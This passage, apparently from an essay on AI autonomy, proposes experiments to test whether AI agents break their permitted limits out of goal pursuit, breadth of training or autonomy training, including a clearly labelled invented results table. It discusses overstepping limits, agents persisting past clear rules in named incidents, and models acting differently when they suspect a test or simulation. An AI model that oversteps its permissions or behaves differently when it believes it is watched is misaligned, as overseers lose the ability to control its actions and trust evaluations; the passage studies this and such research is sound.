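The evidence can distinguish a misunderstanding from persistence, as it did for Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, because a clear rule stops violations caused by misunderstanding but only reduces those caused by persistence. It can also show whether a system is still working on the task people gave it. It can't yet separate goal pursuit from faulty rewards, and both explanations may be true, since the rewards may have taught the model to pursue its goal so persistently. It also can't rule out that a model prefers independence but acts on that preference only when it expects to succeed. However, these incidents provide no good evidence of such a preference, and the models' willingness to stop when they got a clear order or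 an easy way out counts against it.

### Tests that would settle more

Comparing Astra with Sol, or one Claude model with another, can't show whether breadth causes overstepping, because developers change many things between models. A better experiment would vary breadth while holding autonomy training fixed. A laboratory could train one model mainly on programming and another on a much wider range of subjects, then make two versions of each, one with training on long unsupervised projects and one without. All four would get the same programming tasks, permissions and clear limits. They would have to be equally good at the tasks, or differences in skill would confuse the result.

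Here are two invented sets of results, showing how often each version breaks a limit:

| Version | If autonomy training matters | If breadth matters |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow, no autonomy training | 4% | 4% |
| Narrow, autonomy training | 20% | 4% |
| Broad, no autonomy training | 4% | 20% |
| Broad, autonomy training | 20% | 20% |

The first pattern would support the view that autonomy is separable. The second would count against it but wouldn't prove Deutsch right, because broad models might break limits only to finish their assigned work. Someone would have to read the transcripts to see whether the models had questioned the aim or just pursued it harder. Differences this large would show up in a hundred or so runs of each version. Reliably distinguishing a rate of 5 per cent from one of 10 per cent would take more than 400 runs of each, about as many as AISI used in its study of cheating.

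The argument from goals needs to be tested by changing only the obstacle between runs. In the first group of runs, the agent could finish the task within its limits. In the second, it couldn't, and in the third, it couldn't but could quit without penalty. If the agent oversteps to reach its goal, overstepping should be rare in the first group and common in the second. The third group would show how much of the overstepping comes from pursuing the goal rather than from having no acceptable way to stop. Testers should also make it obvious in half the runs that breaking the limit wouldn't help. If the agent overstepped just as often in those runs, it would be acting out of habit rather than to reach the goal.

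Researchers could test Deutsch's claim more directly by offering a system the chance to change its final aims. Suppose an agent manages a library's catalogue for several months, and its operators then give it a file stating its purpose and allow it to rewrite that file. If Deutsch is right that it must be free to choose its own aims, the agent should sometimes replace the purpose with one that nobody suggested, and then act on the new one. An agent of the kind Häggström describes would leave the purpose alone, because rewriting it wouldn't improve the catalogue. The agent's choice might instead depend on its training and on how the operators word the offer.

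The researchers would have to watch what the agent did afterwards, since a model can write down a new purpose and go on cataloguing books as before. They should repeat the offer in different words and include versions that discourage any change. Even then, the agent's real final aim might not be in the file. It could be something that training had instilled, such as pleasing its operators, and an agent that rewrote the file because they seemed to hope for it would be obeying them.

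In all of these experiments, a model may behave differently because it thinks it is in a test or a simulation, and this is already affecting results. In Anthropic's recreation of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Such models might keep rules in real life that they break in a simulation, or break rules that they keep when they suspect a test. AISI's setting in July was not in doubt, because the internet was real, but AISI can hardly repeat that experiment on purpose. Researchers will probably learn more from small breaches in everyday work, such as an agent opening a file it has no permission to read, since these happen in real settings and do little damage.
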